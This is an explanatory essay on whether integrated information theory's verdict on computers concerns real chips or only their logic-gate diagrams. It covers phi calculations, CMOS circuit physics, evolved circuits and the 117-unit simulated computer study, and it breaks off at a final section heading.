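# Treating Transistors as Binary Units: What Integrated Information Theory Assesses When It Assesses a Computer

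## What does integrated information theory assess, and what does it call a physical substrate?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that consciousness depends on the causal powers a physical thing has over itself, and that carrying out a computation of any kind is not enough. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that an ordinary stored-program computer might do everything a person does without experiencing anything. The calculation behind that verdict starts from a diagram of the computer as a network of logic gates, each of which is either 0 or 1 and changes in discrete steps. Engineers use such diagrams to show what a computer computes. IIT's proponents therefore judge computers by a diagram of their computation, even though they hold that computation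 does not suffice for consciousness. Whether their verdict concerns the machine or only the diagram depends on what IIT takes a physical thing to be.

### From experience to causal power

Integrated information theory starts with experience, whereas most scientific accounts of consciousness start with the brain and try to identify which of its processes accompany experience. Tononi and his colleagues look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which presents the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that experience exists and add that every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, unitary and definite, and has structure. In their example, someone who wakes up in a bedroom sees this room and no other, sees its left and right sides together,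 and does not see the wall behind the bed. They reject other candidates, such as space, time and a sense of self, because one can conceive of an experience without them.

To each axiom corresponds a postulate, which is a requirement on the physical thing that supports the experience. IIT's word for that thing is "substrate", meaning a set of units that someone could manipulate and observe. In plain terms the postulates are these:

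- **Existence:** the units must be able to affect something and to undergo effects.
- **Intrinsicality:** the set must have these effects on itself.
- **Information:** in its present state, the set must pick out one particular cause state and one particular effect state of itself.
- **Integration:** it must do so as a whole, so that cutting it into parts would lose something.
- **Exclusion:** it must have a definite membership and a definite grain, meaning a definite fineness of units, time steps and states.
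- **Composition:** subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own inside the whole, and these must overlap to form a structure.

The postulates do not follow deductively from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an inference to a good explanation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, writing about an earlier version, also classes it as abduction. The entry's example is epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious states have causes but no effects. An epiphenomenalist can grant that experience exists and still deny that whatever exists must have causal power. The axioms concern experience, not transistors or gates, so whatever IIT implies about a computer comes from the postulates and the further assumptions needed to apply them.

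The most important of those assumptions is the meaning of "physical". IIT defines it operationally. Something exists physically if an experimenter can show that changing its state makes a difference and that other changes make a difference to it. Albantakis and colleagues trace the idea to a passage in Plato's *Sophist*, in which the power either to act or to be acted on is enough for real existence. IIT requires both. The definition does not mention matter or energy. Tononi and Boly write that a substrate's causal power amounts to the fact that doing one thing produces another with a probability above chance, and that there is no need to add properties such as mass and charge, or laws that govern them.

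### The table of interventions

Everything an experimenter could learn in this way goes into one table, the transition probability matrix (TPM). For each possible state of the whole system, the experimenter puts the system into that state, lets it update once, notes the next state, and repeats this until the probabilities are clear. The experimenter has to intervene because someone who only watched the system run would see only the states it happens to visit, and might mistake a correlation with an outside source for an influence within the system. The calculations that follow give equal weight to every possible state of the candidate system, including states it would never reach if left alone. The analyst treats units outside the set under study as background conditions and removes their contribution.

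A TPM of this kind requires a finite number of units and states, and a system that updates in discrete steps. Given the present state of all the units, each unit's next state must also be independent of the others' next states, which rules out instantaneous influence between units. Tononi and Boly explicitly name two of these assumptions, finitism (the substrate has finitely many units) and atomism (it has a finest grain). They say the theory needs both because it works by finding minima and maxima, which might not exist without a finite set of smallest units.

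### Two units that copy each other

System integrated information, written φs and read "small phi", measures how far a set of units acts on itself as a whole. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) introduced the current definition. Two units are enough to show how it works, and the numbers below come from applying the formulas in Albantakis and colleagues to an invented pair.

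Units A and B each have the states 0 and 1. At every step A takes on the state that B had, and B takes on the state that A had, but each copy goes wrong one time in ten. Writing A's state first, the TPM is:

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

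Suppose both units are now 1. The most likely next state is again 11, with a probability of 0.81, compared with an average of 0.25 across all four possible present states. The figures for the previous state are the same, so 11 is also the most likely cause. In the theory's terms, the pair in state 11 "specifies" 11 as both its cause and its effect.

Now cut the connection from A to B. The analyst does this by feeding B a coin toss in place of A's state and leaving everything else alone. B then becomes 1 half the time whatever A was, and the probability that 11 leads to 11 drops from 0.81 to 0.45. The formula for what the cut destroys is

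φ = p × log₂(p / q),

where p is the probability of the specified state with the system intact and q its probability after the cut. Here that gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.45), or about 0.69. The unit is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability. Cutting both connections lowers q to 0.25 and raises the loss to 1.37.

There are usually many ways to cut a system, and φs is the loss across the weakest one, the minimum partition. The justification is a "principle of minimal existence", on which nothing exists more than the least it exists; proponents compare a chain and its weakest link. Since a cut through many connections will tend to destroy more than a cut through few, the analyst first divides each loss by the number of possible connections that the cut severs, and picks the minimum from the results. For this pair every cut comes out at 0.69 per connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such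 ties in favour of the cut with the larger undivided loss, so φs is 1.37. (The analyst runs the calculation for causes as well as effects and keeps the smaller figure. In this case they agree.)

Compare a pair in which only one unit copies the other. B still copies A and still errs one time in ten, but A ignores B and tosses a fair coin at each step:

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
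|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The rows for 00 and 01 match, and so do those for 10 and 11, because B's state doesn't affect what either unit does next. The pair has some power over its own future, since a 1 in A makes a 1 in B likely. But replacing the path from B to A with noise leaves the table unchanged, so p equals q, the logarithm is zero, and φs is zero.

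The same argument applies to every feed-forward system. If influence runs in only one direction, some part of the system receives nothing from the rest, so cutting the paths into that part changes nothing. More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can be reached from every other by following connections. This result depends on allowing cuts in one direction at a time. Marshall and colleagues defend such cuts by saying that a unit belongs to a whole only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it. A critic who thought one direction was enough would not accept that φs is zero in these systems.

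Albantakis and colleagues point out that a feed-forward system, which has a φs of zero, can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any discrete system with feedback, so it could behave exactly like a conscious one. This argument does not cover ordinary computers, which have feedback in their memory circuits. For those, Tononi and Boly rely on the separate calculation over logic gates, in which the computer divides into many small modules.

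Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (April 2026) revised φs in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. They consider a single unit that copies its own state perfectly. An experimenter can set it to 0 and to 1 and see the difference, but left to itself the unit has only one possible next state, and so, they argue, it cannot make a difference to itself. They therefore cap φs at −log₂ p, which they call intrinsic differentiation and which shrinks to zero as the next state becomes certain. The cap lowers φs from 1.37 to 0.30 for the noisy pair above, and from 2 to 0 for a pair of perfect copiers. Textbook logic gates never err, so any circuit made of them now scores zero at the grain at which the engineer drew it. Mayner and colleagues add that coarser grains can bring alternatives back, because many fine states may lie behind one coarse state, so a zero at one grain does not rule out a higher score at a coarser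 one.

### Complexes, and the quantity of consciousness

Many overlapping sets of units can have positive φs at once, so a positive value is not enough to make a set conscious. To choose among them, proponents invoke the exclusion postulate and a "principle of maximal existence", which holds that what exists is what exists the most. A complex is a set of units whose φs is higher than that of every set that overlaps it, and only complexes can be substrates of experience. The analyst finds the set with the highest φs, removes its units, and repeats the search on the rest. In an eight-unit network that Marshall and colleagues worked through in 2023, this procedure yields a single unit with φs of 0.49, a ring of five with 0.12 and a pair with 0.06. Many other combinations of the eight units had positive values but were not complexes.

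A set of units can fail to qualify as a complex by a small margin. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units with a φs of 0.15, four of which have a φs of 0.27 by themselves. To an outside observer, the six would behave as a well-integrated whole. According to the theory, only the four form an entity that exists for itself, and the other two form a minor complex.

Candidates also compete across grains, both of units (neurons against the molecules inside them and the groups they form) and of time (milliseconds against seconds). A coarser unit is eligible only if it meets conditions of its own. The mutually copying pair is a complex if one considers only single units and single steps, since neither unit alone influences its own next state. To call it a complex without qualification, one would have to check the other grains as well. Likewise, saying that a group of logic gates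 is or is not a complex requires comparing it with every overlapping set, including sets of much smaller things.

φs determines which sets of units count as entities, but the quantity of consciousness is a different number, structure integrated information, written Φ and read "big phi". To calculate it, the analyst finds the cause and effect that each subset of the complex has within the complex. An irreducible cause and effect is called a distinction, and a relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap. Φ is the sum of the values of all distinctions and relations. In the copying pair, A's cause and effect are both in B, and B's are both in A. This gives two distinctions, each with a value of 0.76. Each distinction also has a relation of equal value between its own cause and effect, so Φ is about 3.05.

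A system's φs and Φ can differ greatly. A one-way ring of six noisy units in Albantakis and colleagues has a φs of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65. Six units in a denser and more specialized network reach a Φ of 11,452, from 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Φ can mean something different in older literature. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) measured Φ itself by cutting the system at its weakest point.

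Because both quantities come from the TPM, they depend on what a system could do as well as what it is doing. When Albantakis and colleagues switched off one unit in a five-unit network, Φ fell somewhat from its original 22.26. They then fixed the same unit in the off state, so that it could not turn on. The pattern of activity was identical, but the complex shrank to four units and Φ dropped to 3.35.

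They also compare three small circuits that count eight coins before opening a tollgate. All three give the same outputs and step through eight overall states in the same order, differing only in how their three binary units connect. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, while the third is not a single entity. These circuits are free of noise, so under the 2026 revision none of them would have a positive φs at this grain, and the comparison would need noisy units. The example partly resolves the opening puzzle by showing that a wiring diagram contains more than the computation, since IIT treats these three diagrams differently even though they share one computation. Yet all three circuits consist of two-state units that update in step, and the analysis takes this as given.

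### The claim that the table is the physical system

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) holds that, at the finest grain, a TPM is the physical system itself rather than a model of something with a further nature: "What a micro physical system is, is just its TPM". The paper defines micro units as the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe. It argues that each has exactly two states, because a third would require an internal mechanism to tell the states apart, and the unit would then not be the finest. According to the paper, the TPM over all micro units is the physical universe and does not merely describe it, and there is no mass, charge or spin underneath.

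This resolves the puzzle for imaginary systems. If someone stipulates a world of two micro units and supplies the table for the copying pair, there is nothing more to ask about what the units are made of. The diagram omits no voltages because that world has none, and the results are exact within it. Albantakis and colleagues say that their examples are of this sort, very simple simulated networks and not causal models of actual substrates.

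In a chip, however, engineers can set and measure voltages inside a logic gate, so gates are not the finest units that one can manipulate and observe. The identity between table and thing therefore applies to the table over the chip's micro units, whatever those turn out to be, and does not by itself justify using a table of gates. The gate-level table would have to follow from the micro table as a coarser description, and would then need a higher φs than its competitors. A defender of the gate level cannot appeal to what gates are made of either, because only differences that show up in the micro table count. Critics likewise cannot credit the chip with physical richness beyond its causal powers. If two objects have the same micro table and are in the same state, IIT's verdict on both must be the same.

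Nobody has such a table for a real object. Tononi and Boly concede in a note that a complete description is possible only for idealized systems, and that analyses of realistic ones must rely on assumptions, heuristics and approximations. Even with a complete table, a full analysis is feasible only for a few units, because the number of candidate systems and cuts grows so fast. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the theory could fail because a discrete and finite set of smallest units may be incompatible with current physics. If nature has no smallest units, the table that the identity claim refers to does not exist.

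In practice, then, someone has to choose a coarser model. Albantakis and colleagues write that a working causal model will be neither complete nor atomic, and will capture the relevant features of what one wants to explain and predict. That is sensible for most of science, but it fits awkwardly with their guideline that what exists from a system's intrinsic perspective must not depend on an observer. A gate diagram captures the features of a computer that matter for predicting its computation. Whether those features also determine the computer's causal power over itself depends on what happens inside the gates.

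## How does a chip turn voltages into zeros and ones, and what is left out?

Engineers build a logic gate from a few transistors. Its inputs and outputs are voltages, which can take any value between zero and the supply voltage. In a gate diagram, 0 and 1 each stand for a range of voltages. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) tells students that "the world is not inherently digital" and that engineers have to make circuits behave digitally. They use gates that push voltages towards the two extremes and a clock that gives signals time to settle.

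### From transistor to inverter

Most digital chips use field-effect transistors, in which a channel of silicon connects two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a very thin layer of insulation. This gate is an electrode, not a logic gate. In an n-channel transistor, a positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon below. Hardly any current flows until the gate voltage reaches a threshold, around 0.5 volts in a modern process according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017). Above the threshold, the electrons form a conducting layer whose resistance falls as the gate voltage rises. The current also increases with the voltage between source and drain, at first in proportion to it and then only slightly. The current therefore varies continuously with both voltages rather than simply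 being on or off.

A p-channel transistor works with the polarities reversed, so it conducts when its gate voltage is low. An inverter, the logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, needs one transistor of each type. The p-channel transistor sits between the supply and the output wire, the n-channel transistor sits between the output wire and ground, and the input wire connects to both gate electrodes. A low input makes the p-channel transistor conduct, which charges the output to the supply voltage. A high input makes the n-channel transistor conduct, which drains the output to zero. At intermediate inputs both conduct, and the output settles at the voltage where the two currents are equal.

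McMaster University's *CMOS Logic Design*, a set of lecture notes, gives the equations for an inverter with a 5 V supply and thresholds of 1 V. Current chips run at lower voltages, but the curve has the same general shape. For two equally strong transistors the equations give these steady outputs:

| Input (V) | Output (V) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | 5.00 |
| 1.2 | 4.99 |
| 1.5 | 4.95 |
| 2.0 | 4.73 |
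| 2.4 | 4.17 |
| 2.5 | drops from 3.5 to 1.5 |
| 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 0.27 |
| 4.0 or more | 0.00 |

An input of 1.5 V is a poor 0. It exceeds the n-channel transistor's threshold by 0.5 V, so that transistor conducts weakly, with a current proportional to 0.5², or 0.25. The p-channel transistor is 2.5 V past its own threshold. If the output is x volts below the supply, the p-channel current is proportional to (2 × 2.5 − x)x. The two currents are equal when x is about 0.05, so the output is 4.95 V. When that output feeds a second, identical inverter, the second inverter's p-channel transistor is off and its n-channel transistor conducts strongly, so its output falls to 0 V, a perfect 0.

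Gates restore signals in this way because the curve is nearly flat at both ends and very steep in the middle. MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this with an analog circuit that copies its input voltage. Each copy is slightly off, the next stage cannot separate the error from the signal, and the errors add up until the result is useless.

### The forbidden band

To use such gates, engineers must specify which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. A single dividing line at 2.5 V would not work, because a tiny disturbance near the line would flip the reading and because the position of the steep part of the curve varies between inverters. With the matched transistors above, the steep part runs from 2.13 to 2.88 V. In a worked example from McMaster, with a 5.2 V supply and an n-channel transistor 2.5 times as strong as its partner, it runs from 1.83 to 2.53 V.

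Designers therefore leave a band in the middle, the forbidden zone, in which a gate may read a voltage as 0 or 1 and need not be consistent. They also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example, a gate must output at most 0.5 V for a 0 and at least 3.5 V for a 1, but it must read any input up to 1 V as a 0 and any input from 3 V up as a 1. The half-volt difference in each case is the noise margin, the amount of interference a signal can pick up between gates and still be read correctly. Every wire still passes through the forbidden zone when it switches between 0 and 1.

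Voltage differences within the permitted ranges also have effects. Raising the inverter's input from 1.2 to 1.5 V leaves it a 0 but lowers the output from 4.99 to 4.95 V. If that output feeds a second inverter, the second inverter's output settles at 0 V either way. But it gets there slightly sooner with an input of 4.99 V, because its n-channel transistor conducts slightly better than at 4.95 V.

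### The clock

Most chips use memory elements and a clock to remove timing differences. The simplest memory element is a pair of inverters in a loop. When one output is high the other is low, and each inverter drives the other to stay that way. A latch adds a switch. While the switch connects the loop to the input, the latch follows the input, and when the switch disconnects it, the loop holds the last value. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains, two latches back to back make a register, or flip-flop, which stores its input at the instant the clock signal rises and keeps it until the next rise.

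Only the registers wait for the clock. The logic gates between them respond as soon as their inputs change, one after another, and may switch back and forth before they settle. The clock period has to be long enough for this to finish. MIT's *Clocks* (2005) gives the condition as

T(cycle) ≥ T(register) + T(logic) + T(setup),

where T(register) is the time a register takes to put out its new value, T(logic) is the delay of the slowest path through the gates, and T(setup) is the time for which a register's input must be steady before the clock rises. The input must also stay steady for a short hold time afterwards, so a signal must not arrive too early either. A slower clock cures a path that is too slow, but a path that is too fast requires a new design.

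Suppose the register takes 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the slowest path through the logic takes 800, and the setup takes 50. With a clock period of 900 picoseconds, a signal that takes 500 picoseconds to get through the logic leaves the same bit in the register as one that takes 799. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that, in practice, it largely doesn't matter when each signal changes.

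This works only if inputs respect the setup and hold times, and an input from outside, or from a part of the chip with another clock, can change at any moment. If it changes just as a latch closes, both wires of the loop may be near the middle of the voltage range. The latch is then metastable, like a ball balanced on top of a hump. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, derives how it escapes. The voltage difference V between the two wires grows exponentially,

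V(t) = V₀ × e^(t/τ),

where V₀ is the difference at the moment the latch closed and τ is a constant of the circuit, 10 picoseconds in one of Ginosar's examples. The closer V₀ is to zero, the longer the latch takes, and no finite time is long enough for every case.

A latch becomes metastable two million times a second if its clock runs at one gigahertz, its input changes 100 million times a second and its vulnerable window is 20 picoseconds. This rarely matters, because the chance that it is still metastable after a time t shrinks as e^(−t/τ). If designers give it one clock cycle to settle, Ginosar calculates a mean time between failures of 4 × 10²⁹ years. However, this figure is very sensitive to τ. At low voltage and high temperature, τ might be 100 picoseconds and the window 200, in which case an input that changes only a thousand times a second causes a failure every minute or two. Adding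 flip-flops to give the signal three cycles to settle raises the interval to about 1,000 years.

Ginosar also points out that in the most evenly balanced cases, thermal noise (the random jitter of voltages in any warm conductor) is much larger than V₀, so it can determine whether the chip stores a 0 or a 1.

### What the gate diagram omits

The binary, clocked description leaves out the following features of the circuit. The last column gives the main measures that keep them from changing any bits.

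| Omitted feature | Physical effect | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate voltages | They alter how strongly and how fast the next gate switches | Steep transfer curves and noise margins |
| Varying delays | Signals arrive at different moments | A clock period longer than the slowest path |
| Leakage | Stored charge drains through transistors that are nominally off | Feedback in latches, regular rewriting of memory cells |
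| Charge stored on wires | A voltage depends on earlier events | A conducting path from each output to supply or ground |
| Coupling between neighbouring wires | A change on one wire shifts the voltage on another | Noise margins |
| Shared supply | Heavy switching in one place lowers the supply voltage elsewhere | Noise margins |
| Shared silicon | The silicon's own voltage shifts the thresholds of transistors built in it | A firm connection from the silicon to ground |
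| Heat | It changes resistances, thresholds and delays | Spare margin in voltage and timing |
| Thermal noise | Voltages fluctuate at random | Noise margins, extra time for latches to settle |

Some of these effects are large, and engineers manage them constantly. In the common type of computer memory, each bit is a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the machine has to read and rewrite every bit about every ten milliseconds, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. By the McMaster threshold formula, a one-volt difference between a transistor's source and the surrounding silicon would raise the threshold from 1 V to roughly 1.25 V.

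Intermediate voltages and delays add detail to connections that the diagram already shows, but coupling, the shared supply, the shared silicon and heat can let gates affect each other where the diagram shows no connection. IIT's table also requires the units' next states to be independent of each other. A dip in the shared supply can violate this requirement by disturbing many gates at once, so that their errors occur together. For a valid table, an analyst has to include the supply among the units or hold it fixed as a background condition.

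### Circuits that depended on the omitted physics

Such unmarked connections were essential to a circuit built by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how an evolutionary algorithm designed the circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steady at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. It had no clock or external timing components, and its cells respond in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones oscillate.

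The algorithm started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a full configuration of the 100 cells. It loaded each configuration onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It then produced the next generation by copying and recombining the better strings, with a few random changes. After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

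To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them one at a time at a constant 0 or 1 and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without harming the circuit. Some of these had no path to the output through any wire or cell. The most important of them produced a value that no other cell took as an input, yet fixing that value badly degraded the circuit. Two other active signals did pass through the same cell. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced the rest of the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

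Fixing a cell's value is the kind of intervention IIT relies on. By that test, the unconnected cells affected the rest of the circuit, even though they have no effect on the output in a gate diagram of the same configuration.

The circuit also depended on temperature and on which part of the chip it occupied. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C it began to make brief errors. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

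In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell (1999) then tried to explain how the circuit kept time. Whenever the input went high, the cells all settled into fixed logic values within about 20 billionths of a second, and no activity was detectable until the input fell again. Within 200 billionths of a second after that fall, the output took the right value for how long the input had been high. Once settled, the bits were the same during a long pulse as during a short one, so something other than the bits must have differed. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour. The unconnected cells probably mattered because they lie on or beside the route of signals whose exact delays are critical.

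This is a larger omission than a missing wire in the diagram, because the circuit behaved differently on two occasions when its binary state and input were the same. Its binary state was therefore not its full state. The chip was a commercial digital chip, and its cells had the same kinds of stray capacitance and coupling as those in any other design. But Thompson had deliberately removed the clock and allowed feedback loops that digital designers forbid, so the experiment doesn't show that these influences alter bits in a processor working within its specifications.

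A related experiment used ten separate transistors and no digital chip. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report 20 attempts to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, of which ten succeeded. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. The causes that mattered in these cases lay outside the circuit, and an analysis in IIT would treat them as background.

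Conventional clocked hardware can also fail in ways that its gate diagram excludes. Ginosar tells an anonymized story of an interplanetary spacecraft that ran through a year of tests without a fault, then burned out its power supply in the laboratory. Its designers had sent one external signal into two parallel synchronizers, circuits that give a metastable latch time to settle. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and this inconsistent state switched on too many units at once. In a gate diagram, two identical flip-flops with the same input and clock always take the same next value, so this event has zero probability.

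### An accurate description that is not complete

Such failures are rare because engineers spend much of their effort preventing them. If voltages start in the permitted ranges, signals have time to settle, and the power supply and temperature stay within limits, the present bits and inputs almost always determine the next bits. The exact voltages and delays can vary a good deal without changing the result, so a programmer can ignore them.

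The bits do not specify the chip's exact voltages, stored charges or temperatures. An experimenter who changed any of these would find effects elsewhere in the chip, even if no bit ever changed. Under IIT's definition of the physical, these effects are more than implementation detail, but only an analysis at finer levels could determine whether they raise or lower φs.

The same gate diagram can also describe physically very different machines. Porter (2007), in *The Design of a Relay-Based Computer*, built the usual logic functions from relays, which are switches that an electromagnet pulls one way and a spring pulls back. A wire connected to the 12-volt supply is a 1, and a wire not connected to it is a 0. Porter could mostly ignore charge and capacitance, which dominate chip design, but he had to watch for current running backwards along a wire into another circuit, which could turn a 0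 into a 1. The same symbol represents an inverter in his machine, which has a coil, a moving contact and a spring, and an inverter on a chip, which has two transistors and some stored charge.

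## Which units did proponents choose when they analysed a computer?

To fill in IIT's table for a chip, an analyst has to decide what the chip's units are. Proponents suggested transistors in 2015 but made no calculation. The calculation they published in 2024 used abstract two-state elements, arranged as a small computer, as its units.

### A conjecture about transistors

Tononi and Koch (2015) consider a computer that simulates a human brain in detail, including the biophysics of its neurons and synapses. They argue that the simulated brain has no causal power, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the machine running it. But they grant that the computer is as real as a brain, and they propose analysing its physical components. The analyst would identify elements, "say transistors", work out what each combination of them specifies about past and future states, find the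 complexes, and determine the scale of space and time at which Φ peaks.

Tononi and Koch did not carry this out. They "suspect" that the computer would probably not form a large complex of high Φ and would break down into many small ones of low Φ, because digital circuits have small fan-in and fan-out. Fan-in is the number of inputs an element has, and fan-out is the number of other elements its output drives. A logic gate typically has a few of each, whereas a neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections. They do not derive the conclusion from this premise, but they presumably reason that sparse wiring offers many places where a cut destroys little. Elsewhere in the paper they show a network, which is not a model of a chip, in which five small groups have a Φ of 0.19 each and the larger system containing them has only 0.03, so the groups are complexes and the larger system is not. Whether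 the fan-in argument holds for anything smaller than a gate is a separate question.

They also expect causal power to peak at the fast time scale of the computer's clock. This combines transistors with a time step that belongs to a description in terms of registers, since registers wait for the clock but most of a chip's transistors do not. The search over time scales that Tononi and Koch recommend would have to show that causal power is higher at the clock period than at every shorter interval, and nobody had done that search.

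The abstract of *Consciousness* is more confident than the passage it summarizes. There, the theory "implies" that digital computers would experience next to nothing. (It is next to nothing rather than nothing because, according to Tononi and Koch, even a light sensor joined to a memory element has a minimal experience, and each small complex in the computer might have one too.)

Tononi and Koch also vary in what they count as a basic element. Their published glossary defines an element as a minimal component with at least two states, such as a neuron or a logic gate, but adds that, strictly speaking, these are macro-elements composed of micro-elements such as molecules, which consist of atoms. The glossary in the 2014 preprint lacks this qualification, and a note in the preprint gives transistors as an example of the micro-elements inside a computer. A transistor contains many atoms, so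 it is a macro-element by the published glossary's definition.

In the same note in the preprint of *Consciousness*, attached to the sentence about the clock, Tononi and Koch consider two other choices of unit. One is a Turing machine, an idealized computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table. They point out that such a machine can mimic any digital computer, and they place its causal power in the moving head, which follows one instruction at a time. The other is the Internet, with each connected computer as one element that is either online or offline. They think engineers could in principle arrange these elements into a complex of high Φ, although today's Internet works differently. But they again expect no large complex if the elements are the transistors inside the computers. They therefore recognized early on that the answer could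 depend on the choice of unit.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) repeats the prediction, still with the word "likely", and adds that it holds whatever software the computer runs. It also allows that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural one. Proponents therefore objected to how computers are organized rather than to silicon, and they needed to show that this organization gives a computer little causal power over itself.

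### The 117-unit computer

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2025) made the first detailed attempt to show this. Tononi and Koch are among its seven authors. The paper compares pairs of systems built from "simple Boolean units", which have two states and follow logical rules. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and simulates the other system exactly. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe the design and results in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a later essay by four of the same authors.

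The target, the system to be simulated, has four two-state units called P, Q, R and S, so it has 16 possible states. Each state has exactly one successor, so a table with 16 rows of four bits, or 64 bits in all, would describe the target's behaviour completely.

The computer has 117 units. Four of them, the data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. The program and instruction registers hold the target's TPM in coded form. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the current state with the stored TPM to produce the next state. Buffer units hold this result until the clock signal lets it pass to the data registers. Frequency dividers turn the clock signal into slower ones.

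The computer needs eight updates to compute one step of the target, and its data registers stay the same in the meantime. The two systems are functionally equivalent in the sense that reading the registers once every eight updates gives the same sequence of states as in P, Q, R and S, for as long as both systems run.

Their causal structures differ greatly:

| | Four-unit target | 117-unit computer |
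|---|---|---|
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| Does the whole system form a complex? | Yes | No, its φs is 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of four units | At most 6 in each complex |
| Distinctions and relations | Many | Few in each complex |

Complexes cannot overlap, so the 24 complexes contain on average fewer than five units each. A Φ of 6 is also very low, since two units that copy each other without error have a Φ of 4 by the same formulas. The Φ values of the complexes are not added together to give a total for the computer. According to IIT, the complexes would be 24 separate entities, each with its own minimal experience.

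Marshall and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to modular design and to bottlenecks, central components or pathways that many interactions have to pass through. A φs of exactly zero also suggests one-way influence, as in a feed-forward system. The clock is an obvious candidate, because it has to drive the registers but can run without any signal from them. If the model's clock works this way, that alone would stop the 117 units from forming a complex, but it would not explain why the remaining units divide into such small groups.

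### Other programs and larger machines

Proponents then tried a second target, in case the result was peculiar to the first. Its four units, called W, X, Y and Z, follow Rule 110, a rule for cellular automata, which are rows of simple cells that update together. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if the three are 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. The second target's causal structure differs substantially from that of P, Q, R and S. The computer could simulate it too, and still had only simple structures of the same general kind as before.

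The program consists of the states of certain registers, so changing it changes the computer's present state but not its TPM. The TPM lists what the computer would do from every state, and therefore under every program it could hold. Software could therefore affect φs and Φ only because they depend on the present state. Marshall and colleagues report that the result is robust across states. The 117 binary units have 2¹¹⁷ states, or about 10³⁵, which is too many to check individually, so a guarantee covering all of them would have to be derived from the wiring.

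They also argue that the result holds for larger machines. In principle, one can extend the same architecture to simulate any target with any desired precision, and they say its causal structure would remain simple because the features that fragment it persist at every size. They infer this from the design, since nobody can compute φs directly for a machine of realistic size.

The argument applies to larger versions of this particular computer, which would soon become impractical. If the machine stores the target's table row by row, a target of 20 units needs about 21 million bits. Programmers avoid such tables by computing each part of the next state separately. Applying the result to a commercial processor, which is not simply a larger copy of the 117-unit machine, requires assuming that it has the same kinds of bottleneck and one-way path. That is plausible, since processors have clocks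 and shared pathways, but someone would have to check their wiring.

Under the 2026 revision of φs, the contrast in the table above disappears unless coarser grains restore it. Both the target and the computer in this study are deterministic, so the new cap reduces φs to zero at this grain for the four-unit target and for all 24 of the computer's complexes. Marshall and colleagues describe alternative possible states as essential to causal power, and they propose to introduce randomness into the systems they study next. If noise restored the target's φs and left the computer fragmented, the contrast would hold for noisy systems under the revised formula. The figures published so far were calculated with the older formula.

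### What counts as a unit in the model

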